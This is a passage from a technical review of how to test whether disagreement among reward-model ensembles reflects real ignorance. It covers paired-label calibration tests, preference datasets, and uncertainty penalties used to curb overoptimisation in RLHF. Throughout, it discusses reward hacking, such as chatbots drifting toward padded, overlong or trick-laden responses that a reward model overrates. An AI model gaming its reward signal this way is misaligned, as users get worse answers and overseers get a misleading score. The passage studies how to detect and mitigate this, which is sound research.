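Treating spread as a lower bound makes sense if members differ only as ordinary training runs would. A diversity term can create disagreement unrelated to ignorance, and it can also make each member worse, which may cancel the benefit of less correlated errors. Suppose a diversity term lowers the error correlation ρ from 0.8 to 0.3 for five judges but doubles the variance of each judge's error from 1 to 2. By Afrin and Shihab's formulas, the disagreement rises sevenfold, from 0.16 to 1.12, while the error variance of the mean rises slightly, from 0.84 to 0.88. The disagreement therefore changes from an underestimate of the ensemble's error to an overestimate.

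Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, found a similar problem in image classifiers. They trained 574 ensembles of three or four networks, using four loss terms that either encourage or discourage disagreement. Encouraging disagreement improved 73% of the 86 ensembles of small networks trained this way, but it made 61% of the 134 ensembles of large networks worse and had no significant effect on another 29%.

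Abe and colleagues then found that most of the images with the greatest extra disagreement were ones that an ordinary ensemble would have classified correctly. Designing a loss term that creates disagreement only on mistakes would require knowing in advance which predictions were wrong.

A diversity term harms confident, correct predictions most because probabilities can't exceed 1. Suppose p* is 0.98 and four members all predict 0.98. If the diversity term moves three of them to 0.99 and one to 0.55, the mean falls to 0.88. The standard deviation of the members' probabilities rises from 0 to 0.19, which indicates ignorance about a comparison the ensemble previously got exactly right.

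This may be less of a problem for reward models than for image classifiers. On ordinary preference data, many of their predictions are far from certain, so members can differ more without lowering the accuracy of the mean. Abe and colleagues also found that large networks could benefit from diversity terms when they predicted unbounded numbers, because one member's overestimate can offset another's underestimate. Reward margins are unbounded too, so averaging margins might avoid some of the damage. But on clear-cut comparisons, such as a working program against a broken one, good reward models should agree, and a diversity term would make them appear uncertain about something they have learned.

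## How could the spread be tested directly?

An evaluator can separate label noise from ignorance by collecting two independent labels on the same comparison, which isn't possible with only one. In world A, where p* is 0.7 for every comparison, two annotators disagree 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. In world B, where people never disagree about a comparison, the two labels always match. Second labels on ten comparisons would almost certainly be enough to identify the world, because the chance of all ten pairs matching in world A is 0.4%.

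### Calibrated predictions of pairs

A model has second-order calibration if, in every group of comparisons it treats alike, its preference probability equals the average of p* and its reported variance equals the variance of p*. Johnson and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to ordinary calibration on a different task, predicting both labels of a pair at once.

For yes-or-no labels the proof is short. The labels are independent once the comparison is fixed, so the chance that both favour A is (p*)². Over a group of comparisons, the frequency of two labels for A is therefore the average of (p*)², and

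variance of p* = P(both labels favour A) − P(a single label favours A)².

This gives 0.49 − 0.49 = 0 in world A and 0.70 − 0.49 = 0.21 in world B. A model that correctly predicts the frequencies of all four possible pairs therefore also gives the mean and variance of p*. Conversely, the mean and variance determine all four frequencies.

Johnson and colleagues use this result to train networks on pairs of labels. The model predicts one annotator's label after being shown another's, which they describe as letting it cheat. If its prediction already equals p*, seeing the other label should not change it. If p is the prediction before seeing a label for A, and p′ the prediction after, the model's variance is p × (p′ − p). For the programming question, where one label for A should move the prediction from 0.5 to 0.94, the variance is 0.5 × 0.44 = 0.22.

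### More than two labels

Ahdritz and colleagues extend the idea to k independent labels per input. Their kth-order calibration requires a model to predict correctly how often each possible set of k labels occurs within a group. Such a model gives the group's averages of p*, (p*)² and so on up to the kth power. As k grows, kth-order calibration approaches what they call higher-order calibration, where the model's reported distribution matches the whole distribution of p* in the group. For yes-or-no labels, the distance between the two distributions shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k.

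Two labels per comparison are enough for the variance split, because the Bernoulli variance p*(1 − p*) is quadratic in p*. The entropy split needs more labels. Suppose p* is 0.3 for half of one group and 0.7 for the rest. In a second group, p* is 0.5 for 84% of the comparisons, 0 for 8% and 1 for 8%. Both groups have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.04, and two labels match 58% of the time in both. But the average entropy is 0.88 bits in the first group and 0.84 in the second. Three labels per comparison would not reveal this difference either, but with four, all the labels agree 24.8% of the time in the first group and 26.5% in the second.

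### What the image experiments found

Both teams tested their methods on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs, each sorted into one of ten classes by at least 50 people. With that many labels per photograph, their frequencies are close to the true probabilities, so the teams could compare reported uncertainty with actual error.

Johnson and colleagues also made a harder version by adding classes and scrambling the middle of each picture. The table gives each method's average reported variance and average squared prediction error, both summed over the classes.

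| Method | Reported variance | Squared error | Reported variance, harder version | Squared error, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Epinet | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.087 | 0.163 |
| SNGP | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| SNGP trained on pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's variance was about four times too small on the ordinary pictures and ten times too small on the harder ones. Its error nearly tripled on the harder pictures, but its reported variance and its ECE of 0.03 stayed the same, so an evaluator who looked only at those two measures would have missed the increase.

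The other methods trained on the same paired labels as the pair-trained networks but treated them as separate examples, so the improvement came from keeping the two labels together. The pair-trained networks sometimes overfitted and predicted negative variances, which are impossible, so the researchers added a penalty against them. An ordinary network trained on pairs did worse than the SNGP version. It predicted an error of 0.052, but the actual error was 0.068.

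Ahdritz and colleagues left the original network unchanged. They sorted images into 100 groups by the network's favoured class and its confidence, and recorded the set of k labels that people gave each calibration image. They estimated each group's label noise by averaging the entropy of its sets. The error of this estimate on other images fell from 0.307 with two labels per image to 0.158 with five, 0.088 with ten and 0.026 with 50. An ensemble of eight networks, which used no repeated labels, had an error of 0.308. On FER+, a set of about 36,000 photographs of faces with ten labels each, the error of the group estimates fell from 0.349 with two labels to 0.041 with ten.

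Two labels did so poorly here partly because they give an entropy estimate that is too low on average. If p* is 0.5, two labels match half the time, and a matching pair has zero entropy, so the average estimate is 0.5 bits instead of 1. The Bernoulli variance estimated from k labels is also too low on average, but multiplying it by k/(k − 1) corrects this exactly. The poor result for two labels is therefore not evidence against using them to check a variance.

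### A paired-label test for reward models

To test an ensemble of reward models, an evaluator needs held-out comparisons with two independent labels, Y₁ and Y₂. For each comparison, the evaluator calculates

(p̄ − Y₁)(p̄ − Y₂),

where p̄ is the ensemble's mean probability. Because the labels are independent, the expected value of the product is the product of the expected values, which is (p̄ − p*)². The average of these products over many comparisons therefore estimates the ensemble's mean squared error without anyone knowing p*. Johnson and colleagues use the same product to correct a model's reported variances.

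With p̄ = 0.7, the product is 0.09 if both labels favour A, 0.49 if both favour B, and −0.21 if they differ. In world A these cases occur 49%, 9% and 42% of the time, so the average product is zero. In world B the labels never differ, and the average is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

The evaluator then sorts the comparisons into bins by the variance of the members' probabilities and compares the average product with the average variance in each bin. Suppose that in one bin the variance is 0.01 and the average product is 0.04. The ensemble's typical error in that bin is 0.2, twice the members' standard deviation of 0.1. If the average product is 0.0025 instead, the typical error is 0.05, half the standard deviation, and the spread overstates the ensemble's ignorance.

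Swapping the two responses turns p̄ into 1 − p̄ and flips each label, which leaves the product unchanged. The evaluator can therefore enter each comparison once, with the responses in either order.

Halpern and colleagues prove that comparing p̄ with the share of annotators who chose A adds a constant to the squared error, because a share based on a few votes is itself noisy. With four votes and p* = 0.7, the constant is 0.21 / 4 = 0.0525, so even a perfect prediction would appear to have a typical error of 0.23. The constant doesn't change which of two ensembles appears closer to p*, since it is the same for both, but it would invalidate a comparison between the squared error and the reported variance. The product avoids the constant by never multiplying a label by itself.

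The product includes any miscalibration of the mean. If p̄ is 0.8 in a bin where p* is always 0.7, the average product is 0.01 even though p* doesn't vary. To test second-order calibration in the strict sense, an evaluator also has to check the mean and bin by p̄ and the variance together. The combined error is more useful to a developer who wants to know how far the predictions lie from p*.

In a small ensemble, the expected squared error is noticeably larger than the variance even when the spread is correct. Suppose the members' predictions are independent draws from a distribution that correctly describes what the model knows, so that p* behaves like one more draw. The expected squared error of the mean of M members is then (M + 1)/(M − 1) times their expected variance, if the variance is calculated by dividing by M. This ratio is 1.5 for five members and about 1.2 for ten. A five-member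 ensemble with a ratio of 1.5 is therefore consistent with a correct spread, whereas a ratio of four would point to shared error or some other fault.

If the spread fails the test, the same labels can be used to correct it. Johnson and colleagues divide each product by the model's reported variance, average the results, and take an upper confidence limit γ for that average. For a reported variance V, at most a fraction β of comparisons then have a p* further than √(γV/β) from the prediction. This holds whatever the shape of p*. Barber's lower bound on the length of such intervals doesn't apply here, because it is for comparisons with only one label each. But the intervals are wide. With V = 0.01, γ = 1 and β = 0.1, they extend 0.32 on either side of the prediction, about twice as far as a normal distribution would give.

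### How many labels the test needs

A single product is very noisy. If p* and p̄ are both 0.7, its expected value is zero and its standard deviation is 0.21. The standard error of an average over n comparisons is 0.21/√n, so a standard error of 0.002 requires (0.21 / 0.002)² = 11,025 comparisons, or 22,050 labels, per bin. Ten bins would require about 220,000 labels.

That precision is only necessary when the variances are small. If the probabilities from an ensemble's members have a standard deviation of 0.1, the reported variance is 0.01, and a standard error of 0.002 would show whether this is right to within about 40%. Detecting an error as large as the ensemble's on CIFAR-10H requires far less precision. If the reported variance is 0.01 and the true variance is 0.04, a standard error of 0.01, which takes about 440 comparisons, is enough to detect the difference.

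The number of comparisons needed also depends on p̄. The standard deviation of the product is p̄(1 − p̄) when the prediction is exact, so a standard error of 0.002 requires about 15,600 comparisons at p̄ = 0.5 and about 2,000 at p̄ = 0.9.

Collecting more labels on each comparison can reduce the total number of labels the test needs. Four labels form six pairs, and if the prediction is exact, the six products are uncorrelated. About 1,840 comparisons with four labels each then give the same standard error as 11,025 with two, using a third as many labels in total. This reduction disappears where annotators always agree, as in world B, because the extra labels only repeat the first. An evaluator who doesn't know how much people disagree could start with two labels on many comparisons and add more where the two labels differ.

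### Preference datasets with repeated labels

Some public datasets already have several human labels per comparison. MultiPref is the most suitable in size and format. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning how strong people's preferences are, MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons with four labels each, from a pool of 227 annotators. If the developer kept the whole dataset for testing, that would be enough for about five bins with a standard error of 0.002 at p̄ = 0.7, by the calculation above.

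In MultiPref, however, each comparison has two labels from experts with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from crowdworkers. Suppose 90% of experts and 50% of crowdworkers prefer A. For an equal mixture of the two groups, p* is 0.7, and a prediction of 0.7 is exact. But the average product over all six pairs of labels would be −0.013 instead of zero, because four of the six pairs combine an expert with a crowdworker, while only half of the pairs drawn independently from the mixture would. The evaluator can correct this by giving the mixed pairs half of the total weight, or can test the ensemble against each group separately.

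HelpSteer2 has three to five annotators for each of about 12,000 pairs of responses, according to *Diverging Preferences* (2024), a study of why annotators disagree. The annotators rated each response for helpfulness from 1 to 5 instead of choosing between the two, so *Diverging Preferences* infers a preference from the difference in ratings, which leaves ties when the ratings are equal. Halpern and colleagues also use a set of 3,217 comparisons of Reddit summaries with an average of 7.6 human labels each. The largest dataset in their study, PersonalLLM, has ten labels for each of about 263,000 comparisons, but those labels come from models' scores.

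Common ways of cleaning data spoil it for this test. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which adds direct comparisons to HelpSteer2, keeps the three most similar annotations for each task and averages them. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) collects three to five independent annotations and drops the samples on which even the three closest differ by more than two points. Both steps make sense for a developer who wants clear training labels, but an evaluator needs the raw labels from before any filtering. In an extreme case, p* is 0.5 for every comparison and the developer discards every comparison whose two labels differ. All the remaining pairs match, so a perfect prediction of 0.5 gets an average product of 0.25, and the test wrongly indicates total ignorance.

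*Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a large-scale test of predictions against repeated preference labels. Li and colleagues trained language models to state the probability that people prefer one response to another. They found that most existing datasets had too few labels per comparison to give reliable probabilities, so they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to play randomly chosen personas and label each comparison. Each of their 1,000 test comparisons had ten of these labels.

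The best version of their Gemma-2-9B model had a mean squared error of 0.076 against the share of labels. Sampling noise in a share of ten labels accounts for at most 0.025 of this, so most of it was real error. Rescaling the untrained model's outputs gave a lower ECE than this training did (0.083 against 0.088) but a higher squared error (0.084 against 0.076), which is another case where the method with the lower ECE was less accurate about p*.

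Li and colleagues also had human labels, from PandaLM, a set of 1,000 comparisons with three annotators each. They took the majority vote for each comparison, which discards the information in the disagreements, and measured how often the model's preference matched it. Their models output one probability with no spread, so the study tests predictions of p* but not estimates of ignorance.

In their experiments, training on 50,000 comparisons with one label each worked better than training on 5,000 with ten each. The two runs used different training methods, so the number of labels per comparison may not be the only cause. Still, a developer with a limited annotation budget could reasonably buy single labels for the training set and repeated labels only for the test set.

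### Scoring predictions of several labels together

Osband and colleagues evaluate a model's uncertainty by how well it predicts several labels jointly. An ensemble makes a joint prediction by multiplying each member's probabilities for the individual labels, then averaging the products over the members. Ensemble 2, with seven members at 1 and three at 0, therefore predicts two labels for A with probability 0.7, two for B with probability 0.3, and a mixed pair with probability 0. Ensemble 1, whose members all give 0.7, predicts a mixed pair with probability 0.42.

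The joint log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the whole set of labels. Unlike the scores for single labels, it differs between the two worlds.

| World | Ensemble | Reported variance | Average product | Log loss, one label | Joint log loss, two labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.611 | 1.222 |
| A | 2 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.611 | infinite |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.611 | 1.222 |
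| B | 2 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.611 | 0.611 |

The ensemble with the right spread has the lower joint loss in each world. Osband and colleagues also prove that a model with a small joint loss leads to nearly optimal decisions, while one with a small loss on single labels can lead to decisions no better than random guesses.

A joint loss is useful for choosing between ensembles, but it is harder to interpret than the product. A developer can't tell from a value of 1.222 whether the spread is too wide, too narrow or right, because the loss also depends on the label noise and the accuracy of the mean.

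The labels in a joint prediction can also belong to different inputs, which would remove the need for repeated labels. If the model is ignorant of a whole programming language, its errors on two questions about that language should be related, and a good joint prediction would reflect this. But randomly chosen inputs are usually only weakly related, so a group may have to be very large before the joint loss shows anything that the single-label loss does not. Osband and colleagues therefore use dyadic sampling, which picks two inputs and draws the whole group from them, so that the inputs repeat many times.

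An evaluator applying this to preference data would need a fresh label for each repetition. Copying the one available label would make every comparison look free of noise, and ensemble 2 would win in both worlds. Osband and colleagues note that in standard image benchmarks identical images almost always get the same label, so the distinction matters less there than for poems.

On ImageNet, adding an epinet to a trained network hardly changed its loss on single labels but lowered its joint loss below that of an ensemble of 100 networks, with fewer parameters than two of those networks. In the CIFAR-10H experiment, the epinet's reported variance was nearly five times too small. The two studies used different data and training, so these results don't contradict each other, but a method that does better on joint loss may still need a check on the size of its spread.

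Reward models can make joint predictions too. Dwaracherla and colleagues trained one for active learning. It takes a language model's last-layer output and a random input called the epistemic index. Each value of the index gives a complete reward function, which acts like one member of an ensemble.

### Does the spread shrink as data is added?

Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024), in *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, propose a check that needs no repeated labels. A model's estimate of its own ignorance should fall as its training set grows. They prove that mutual information behaves this way on average if the model performs exact Bayesian inference. The expected fall equals the information the new label gives about the label being predicted, and that information can't be negative. A single surprising label can still raise the mutual information.

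They trained small image classifiers on increasing portions of three datasets, from 0.5% of the training data to all of it, and counted how often each increase lowered the average mutual information on test images. For ensembles of ten networks, it fell in 100% of the increases on MNIST, 88% on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and only 42% on CIFAR-10. The theorem covers exact inference, so they attribute the failures to the ensembles' poor approximation of it.

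Their remedy, the conflictual loss, biases each member slightly toward a different class, as if its training data included one invented example of that class for every 20 real ones. The members' predictions then differ until the real data outweighs these biases. With this loss, mutual information fell in at least 96% of the steps on all three datasets. The method doesn't carry over directly to Bradley–Terry reward models, whose two classes are "the first response is better" and "the second is better". Swapping the responses only reverses the sign of the margin, so a member can't be biased toward whichever comes first.

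A spread that grows with more data is a warning sign, and a developer can check for it by retraining on portions of an existing dataset. But the check tests only the direction of change, not the size of the spread. On MNIST, the conflictual ensemble and the ordinary one both passed at every step with almost the same accuracy, although the conflictual ensemble's average mutual information, the measure of its ignorance, was 17 times as high (0.245 versus 0.014).

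An ensemble can also pass the test while its members converge on the same mistake. Conversely, a correct spread may stop shrinking well above zero. If a frozen language model's features don't distinguish the comparisons in world B, the variance of p* within the group stays at 0.21 however many labels the developer adds, so the reported spread should stay at 0.21 too.

### Which annotators and which responses

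The paired-label test requires the two labels to be independent draws from the population that defines p*. Suppose people are evenly divided about a poem but each person's taste is stable. If the same person labels it twice, the labels match, and the test gives an error of 0.5 for the correct prediction of 0.5. Two people who discuss the poem first would cause a similar problem. Two simulated annotators that share a language model's quirks would too, if the evaluator wanted to learn about human preferences.

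The formula for the standard error assumes that comparisons are independent. If 227 people label 10,000 comparisons, each person labels many of them, and one person's unusual taste affects many products in the same way. The formula may then give a standard error that is too small. Resampling whole annotators instead of individual labels would give a more accurate estimate.

Repeated labels on a chatbot's ordinary answers can also only show how well the spread matches the error on answers like those. In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, training against a reward ensemble pushed chatbots towards lists and much longer summaries. Paired labels from before that training would be of little use for measuring how far the ensemble overrated those lists and summaries. The evaluator would have to sample new responses from the trained chatbot and pay for new labels.

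### Large margins

Even a large number of annotators would reveal little about the spread of large margins, because the logistic function flattens out. A margin of 6 gives a preference probability of 0.9975, so annotators would choose the worse response about once in 400 labels. A margin of 10 gives 0.99995, or about once in 22,000 labels. To rule out a margin of 6 with 95% confidence, an evaluator would need about 1,200 labels on the same comparison with no votes for the worse response.

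Measuring the spread is harder still. If half of an ensemble's members give a margin of 6 and half give 10, the standard deviation of the margins is 2, but the variance of the probabilities is only 0.0000015. The paired-label test would need about 730,000 comparisons just to bring its standard error down to the size of that variance, even if annotators never clicked the wrong response by accident. If 2% of labels are random clicks, the worse response wins 1.24% of the time at a margin of 6 and 1.00% at a margin of 10, and most of those votes are accidents.

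The difference hardly affects label prediction. But developers usually train a chatbot on the reward rather than the probability, so four extra points of reward count in full. An ensemble can pass every label-based test while its members disagree widely about rewards in this range.

Comparisons with a response of intermediate quality can recover some of the lost information. If C lies halfway between A and B, a margin of 6 between A and B becomes two margins of 3, and a margin of 10 becomes two of 5. In 1,000 labels on A against C, about 47 would favour C in the first case and about 7 in the second, a difference that is easy to detect. This method relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption that margins add up, and it requires a suitable C for each comparison.

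## Can a miscalibrated spread still be useful?

An ensemble can fail the paired-label test and still have a useful spread. Developers mostly use spread to avoid responses that the reward model overrates, which only requires the spread to be larger on those responses than on others.

A spread that comes from label noise rather than the model's ignorance can also be useful. If responses with noisy labels are often worse than their scores suggest, the spread helps identify which responses to avoid.

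Overrated responses do the most harm when a developer picks the highest-scoring of many candidates, because the winner is likely to have a large positive error. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* gives an upper limit on the winner's expected error. Suppose the errors of the ensemble's mean are centred on zero, have variance v and are no more prone to extremes than a normal distribution. The expected error of the winner among K candidates is then at most √(2v ln K). With v = 1, the limit is 2.9 for 64 candidates and 4.3 for 12,500.

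Ahmed and colleagues trained chatbots on the lowest of three heads' rewards, the measure whose probabilities were miscalibrated. They judged the results with a "gold" model, a larger reward model whose scores they treated as the truth. Chatbots trained on a single reward model eventually got worse gold scores. Training on the lowest of the three heads' rewards reduced this decline and worked about as well as using an ensemble of three separate models. However, the main comparison doesn't include chatbots trained on the heads' average reward, so averaging alone may explain the improvement.

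### Two rules that change the choice

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared the ensemble's mean reward with two more cautious scores. Worst-member scoring uses the lowest reward that any member gives. A spread penalty subtracts a multiple of the variance of the members' rewards:

score = mean reward − λ × variance.

The example below has five members, three responses to one prompt and λ = 0.5.

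| Response | Members' rewards | Mean | Variance | Mean − 0.5 × variance | Lowest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 6, 6, 6, 1 | 5.0 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 1 |
| B | 4, 4, 4, 4, 2 | 3.6 | 0.64 | 3.28 | 2 |
| C | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 0 | 3.00 | 3 |

The mean picks A, the penalty picks B and worst-member scoring picks C.

Suppose the members' rewards lie only a third as far from their mean. The variances are then a ninth as large, but raising λ from 0.5 to 4.5 restores every score, so the penalty still picks B. A developer who tunes λ therefore doesn't need a spread of the right size. Worst-member scoring has nothing to tune, which Coste and colleagues count as an advantage, but it depends on the size of the spread. In the same example, the lowest rewards become 3.67, 3.07 and 3, so worst-member scoring picks A.

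### Training changes the responses

A calibration test on held-out labels covers only the responses in the test set, but training a chatbot produces different ones. Developers usually maximise the reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained chatbot and the original. The ideal solution multiplies each response's original probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

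Suppose one response in 10,000 contains a trick that the reward model overrates, so that the response's reward is 3 points above the rest. With β = 0.3, training makes responses with the trick e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely relative to other responses, and 69% of all responses end up containing it. A test set of 3,000 comparisons from the original chatbot would contain the trick 0.6 times on average. Neither the ECE nor the paired-label test on that set could show that the model overrates the trick, or that the members all agree about it.

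Coste and colleagues found a related problem with ordinary validation loss. They trained five reward models that differed only in their random seeds and checked each for overoptimisation, where the reward model's score keeps rising while quality falls. The model with the highest loss on held-out comparisons did not lead to overoptimisation, but others with lower losses did.

Formal guarantees have the same limitation. The proof that UARM's predicted ranges contain 90% of ratings assumes that new responses come from the same distribution as the calibration data, and Pan and colleagues concede that training may break this assumption. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* extends its bound to a search that reacts to earlier scores, but only if the errors stay centred on zero at every step.

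### How much of the gain comes from averaging?

Coste and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion parameters to label pairs of responses, then flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. They trained ensembles of five reward models on these labels, using the same data but a different random seed for each model. They then used the ensembles to improve a chatbot with 1.4 billion parameters, either by picking the best of up to 12,500 responses per prompt or by training the chatbot with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

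Choosing the best response with an ensemble improved the final gold score by up to about 75% compared with a single reward model, or about 30% without flipped labels. Those figures include ensembles that use only the plain mean, not the spread. The win rates below separate the effect of averaging from the effect of using the spread. They show how often the gold model scored the ensemble's result higher than a single reward model's, so 50% means no benefit.

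| Method and size of each reward model | Mean reward | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 12,500, 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Best of 12,500, 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| Best of 12,500, 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| PPO, 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| PPO, 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% |

When the ensemble only picked responses, averaging produced most of the gain. With the largest reward models, it accounted for 22.3 of the 23.8 points above 50%. In PPO, the penalty added 7 or 8 points beyond the gain from averaging.

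A lucky choice of λ is an unlikely explanation too, because Coste and colleagues found that most reasonable values worked well. That is reassuring for a developer, but it means the experiment provides little evidence about whether the spread was the right size.

General caution is harder to rule out as an explanation, because any rule that keeps a chatbot close to its starting point will prevent some overoptimisation. Coste and colleagues found that a single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2 to prevent overoptimisation, and that this penalty noticeably lowered performance. The two cautious rules needed a penalty of only 0.01, with no notable loss in performance. This suggests that using the spread does more than hold the chatbot back, but the single model also lacked the benefit of averaging, which may explain some of the difference.

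They also measured the spread during PPO. With flipped labels, the variance grew about 2.5-fold when the chatbot trained on the mean, but only about 20% when training also penalised the variance (λ = 0.1). However, penalising any quantity would probably reduce it, whether or not it tracks error.

The result is also limited because Coste and colleagues flipped the same share of labels everywhere, so no type of comparison was noisier than another. The experiment therefore couldn't have detected a penalty that pushed the chatbot away from responses that divide people.

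### Caution that looks like knowledge

Zhai and colleagues rule out averaging as the explanation more cleanly. They trained a chatbot to summarise Reddit posts, using rewards from a diverse ensemble of five LoRA adapters. One run used the ensemble's mean reward alone, and the other added a penalty. A larger reward model labelled the training data and judged the results. Across four seeds, the penalty eliminated the overoptimisation that came from training on the mean alone. Both runs averaged the same members, so the improvement came from the penalty.

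Their score is

mean reward − β₂ × (u − ū),

where u is the standard deviation of the members' rewards for a response and ū is its average over all earlier responses. Only differences in spread matter here, because a response with average spread has no penalty.

The result still doesn't show that spread tracks ignorance, because the spread rose as the chatbot drifted from its starting point, so penalising spread also penalised drift. This was partly intentional. Zhai and colleagues wanted to penalise responses that were improbable under the process that produced the training data, but they couldn't calculate that probability, so they used the spread instead. They acknowledge that the penalty can be too conservative about good responses close to the training data.

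The ordinary LoRA ensemble's spread rose too early in training to separate good responses from those of an overtrained chatbot. No choice of β₂ can fix this, because β₂ multiplies every spread by the same number, which doesn't change their order.

The ECE of about 0.48 for these reward models may only mean that their reward margins were small, so it doesn't prove that a penalty works without calibration. As the formulas read, Zhai and colleagues depart from ordinary ECE by binning comparisons by the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's, then counting how often that difference is positive. Within almost every bin, it is either always or never positive. A perfectly calibrated model that gives 0.7 to its favoured response every time would therefore get an ECE of 0.3, and a model with margins near zero would get almost 0.5.

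In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) gives a more extreme case of caution, using small simulated agents instead of chatbots. The agents moved around a grid with a goal that was worth 10 points and traps that gave points for unwanted behaviour. Singha divided each action's estimated value by a number that grew with the disagreement among five value estimates and three simulated annotators. On the largest grid, trap visits in the last 100 episodes fell from about 4,290 to 274, a 93.6% drop.

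The average reward also fell, from 166 to 1.2. Singha describes this as intended, because the agent gave up the points from the traps. But an agent that regularly reached the goal should have earned far more than 1.2, so this agent probably rarely reached it. An agent that had learned to do almost nothing would avoid the traps just as well. The fall in trap visits doesn't test Singha's assumption that larger uncertainty goes with larger reward errors.

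### UARM's weights depend on size

Pan and colleagues designed UARM for group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which a chatbot writes several responses to each prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages a response.

In the paper's example, a user asks for a brief tip. A helpful response gets a reward of 8, and a padded, repetitive one gets 20. The mean reward across the four responses is 9. The helpful response therefore has an advantage of −0.15 and the padded one has 1.66, so training would discourage the better answer.

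UARM converts the width of each response's range into a noise variance Nᵢ. It subtracts the group's average noise from the variance of the rewards, stopping at zero, and treats the remainder S as real differences in quality. The new advantage is

S / (S + Nᵢ) × (reward − mean) / √S.

The variance of the rewards in the example is about 44. Suppose the noise variance is 100 for the padded response and 4 for each of the other three, an average of 28. S is then 44 − 28 = 16, and the padded response's advantage falls from 1.66 to 0.38. The helpful response's advantage is still negative, at −0.20, because the padded response raises the mean to 9.

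Unlike a penalty with a tuned coefficient, this rule needs ranges of the right width. If every range were half as wide, the padded response would have an advantage of 1.08. If every range were twice as wide, the average noise would be 112, more than the total variance, so S would be almost zero. All four advantages would then be almost zero too, and the chatbot would learn almost nothing from the group.

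The published formula appears to contain that second error. It divides the full width of the range by 1.645 to get a standard deviation. But for a normal distribution, a 90% range is 2 × 1.645 standard deviations wide, so the formula doubles the standard deviation and quadruples the variance.

The effect on a real chatbot is unknown. Pan and colleagues write in their abstract that UARM reduces reward hacking, but their experiments measure only how well it predicts held-out ratings. They leave tests of chatbot training to future work.

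### Shuffling the spread

To test whether a penalty works because the spread carries information about particular responses, a developer could run the same penalty with uninformative spreads. If the spread is held constant, the penalty subtracts the same amount from every response's reward and leaves their order unchanged, which is equivalent to using the mean reward. Coste and colleagues and Zhai and colleagues already ran this control by using the mean, and their runs rule out averaging as the full explanation for their PPO results.

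Another way is to shuffle the spreads among responses. This keeps the coefficient and the distribution of penalties but breaks the link between each response and its own spread. In the table of three responses, A wins under the penalty in four of the six possible arrangements of the variances, and B wins in the other two.

The developer should also rule out general caution by shuffling the penalties only among responses to the same prompt that have drifted about equally far from the original chatbot. Responses that have drifted further would still have larger penalties on average. If the shuffled penalty worked as well as the real one, the gain would come from caution, but if the real penalty worked better, the spread would contain information about individual responses. Neither Coste and colleagues nor Zhai and colleagues report such a test.

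Even if the real penalty clearly won, that would not show what useful information the spread contains. For instance, the spread might be higher for long responses, and the reward model might overrate length. The penalty would then help for as long as the reward model kept overrating length.

A version of UARM with constant noise variance would also be informative. If the noise variance were 28 for all four responses in the example, every advantage would shrink to 60% of its ordinary value. The shrinkage is greatest in groups whose rewards vary little, so even a constant noise variance makes training more cautious.

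### When does a penalty need the true variance?

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* gives a reason for requiring that the variance in a penalty track true epistemic uncertainty. The paper's derivation assumes an adversary who may replace the ensemble's distribution of rewards with a worse one, at a cost of β times the KL divergence between the two. The lowest value that the adversary can achieve, including that cost, is

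−β × ln(average of e^(−reward/β)).

This approaches the mean reward as β grows and the lowest member's reward as β approaches zero. If the rewards are normally distributed, it equals the mean minus 1/(2β) times the variance. All three scores that Coste and colleagues tested are therefore versions of one formula, and λ should be 1/(2β).

With λ fixed in this way, the penalty depends heavily on the size of the spread. If β is 0.1, then λ is 5. A standard deviation of 0.5 then gives a penalty of 1.25, while a standard deviation of 1 gives a penalty of 5. The paper acknowledges that a freely tuned λ "may be absorbing miscalibration", which would explain why penalties can work with a spread of the wrong size.

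Tuning a single λ can correct a spread that is half as large as it should be on every response, but not one that is half as large as it should be on programming answers and twice as large on poems. Shared error causes this problem because the members may agree on one type of mistake and disagree on another. The best λ may also change during training as the chatbot produces new kinds of response. To tune it, a developer needs a trustworthy judge of those responses. Experiments use a gold model for this, but in practice the developer would need human labels.

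Tuning also can't remove the random error in a small ensemble's variance. According to the same paper, this error is about 71% for five members. The normal approximation can fail as well. Suppose eight of ten members give a response a reward of 2 and the other two give it −1, so the mean is 1.4 and the variance is 1.44. With β = 0.2, the exact formula gives −0.68, but subtracting the variance penalty from the mean gives −2.2, which is lower than any member's reward.

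### Filtering out the extremes

Using the spread as a filter requires less calibration than using it as a penalty. Bukharin and colleagues generated responses to make two reward models disagree, then kept only those that the first model scored above the average for ordinary responses and on which the disagreement was more than 1.96 standard deviations above its ordinary level. Because this cut-off is relative, the overall size of the spread doesn't affect which responses pass.

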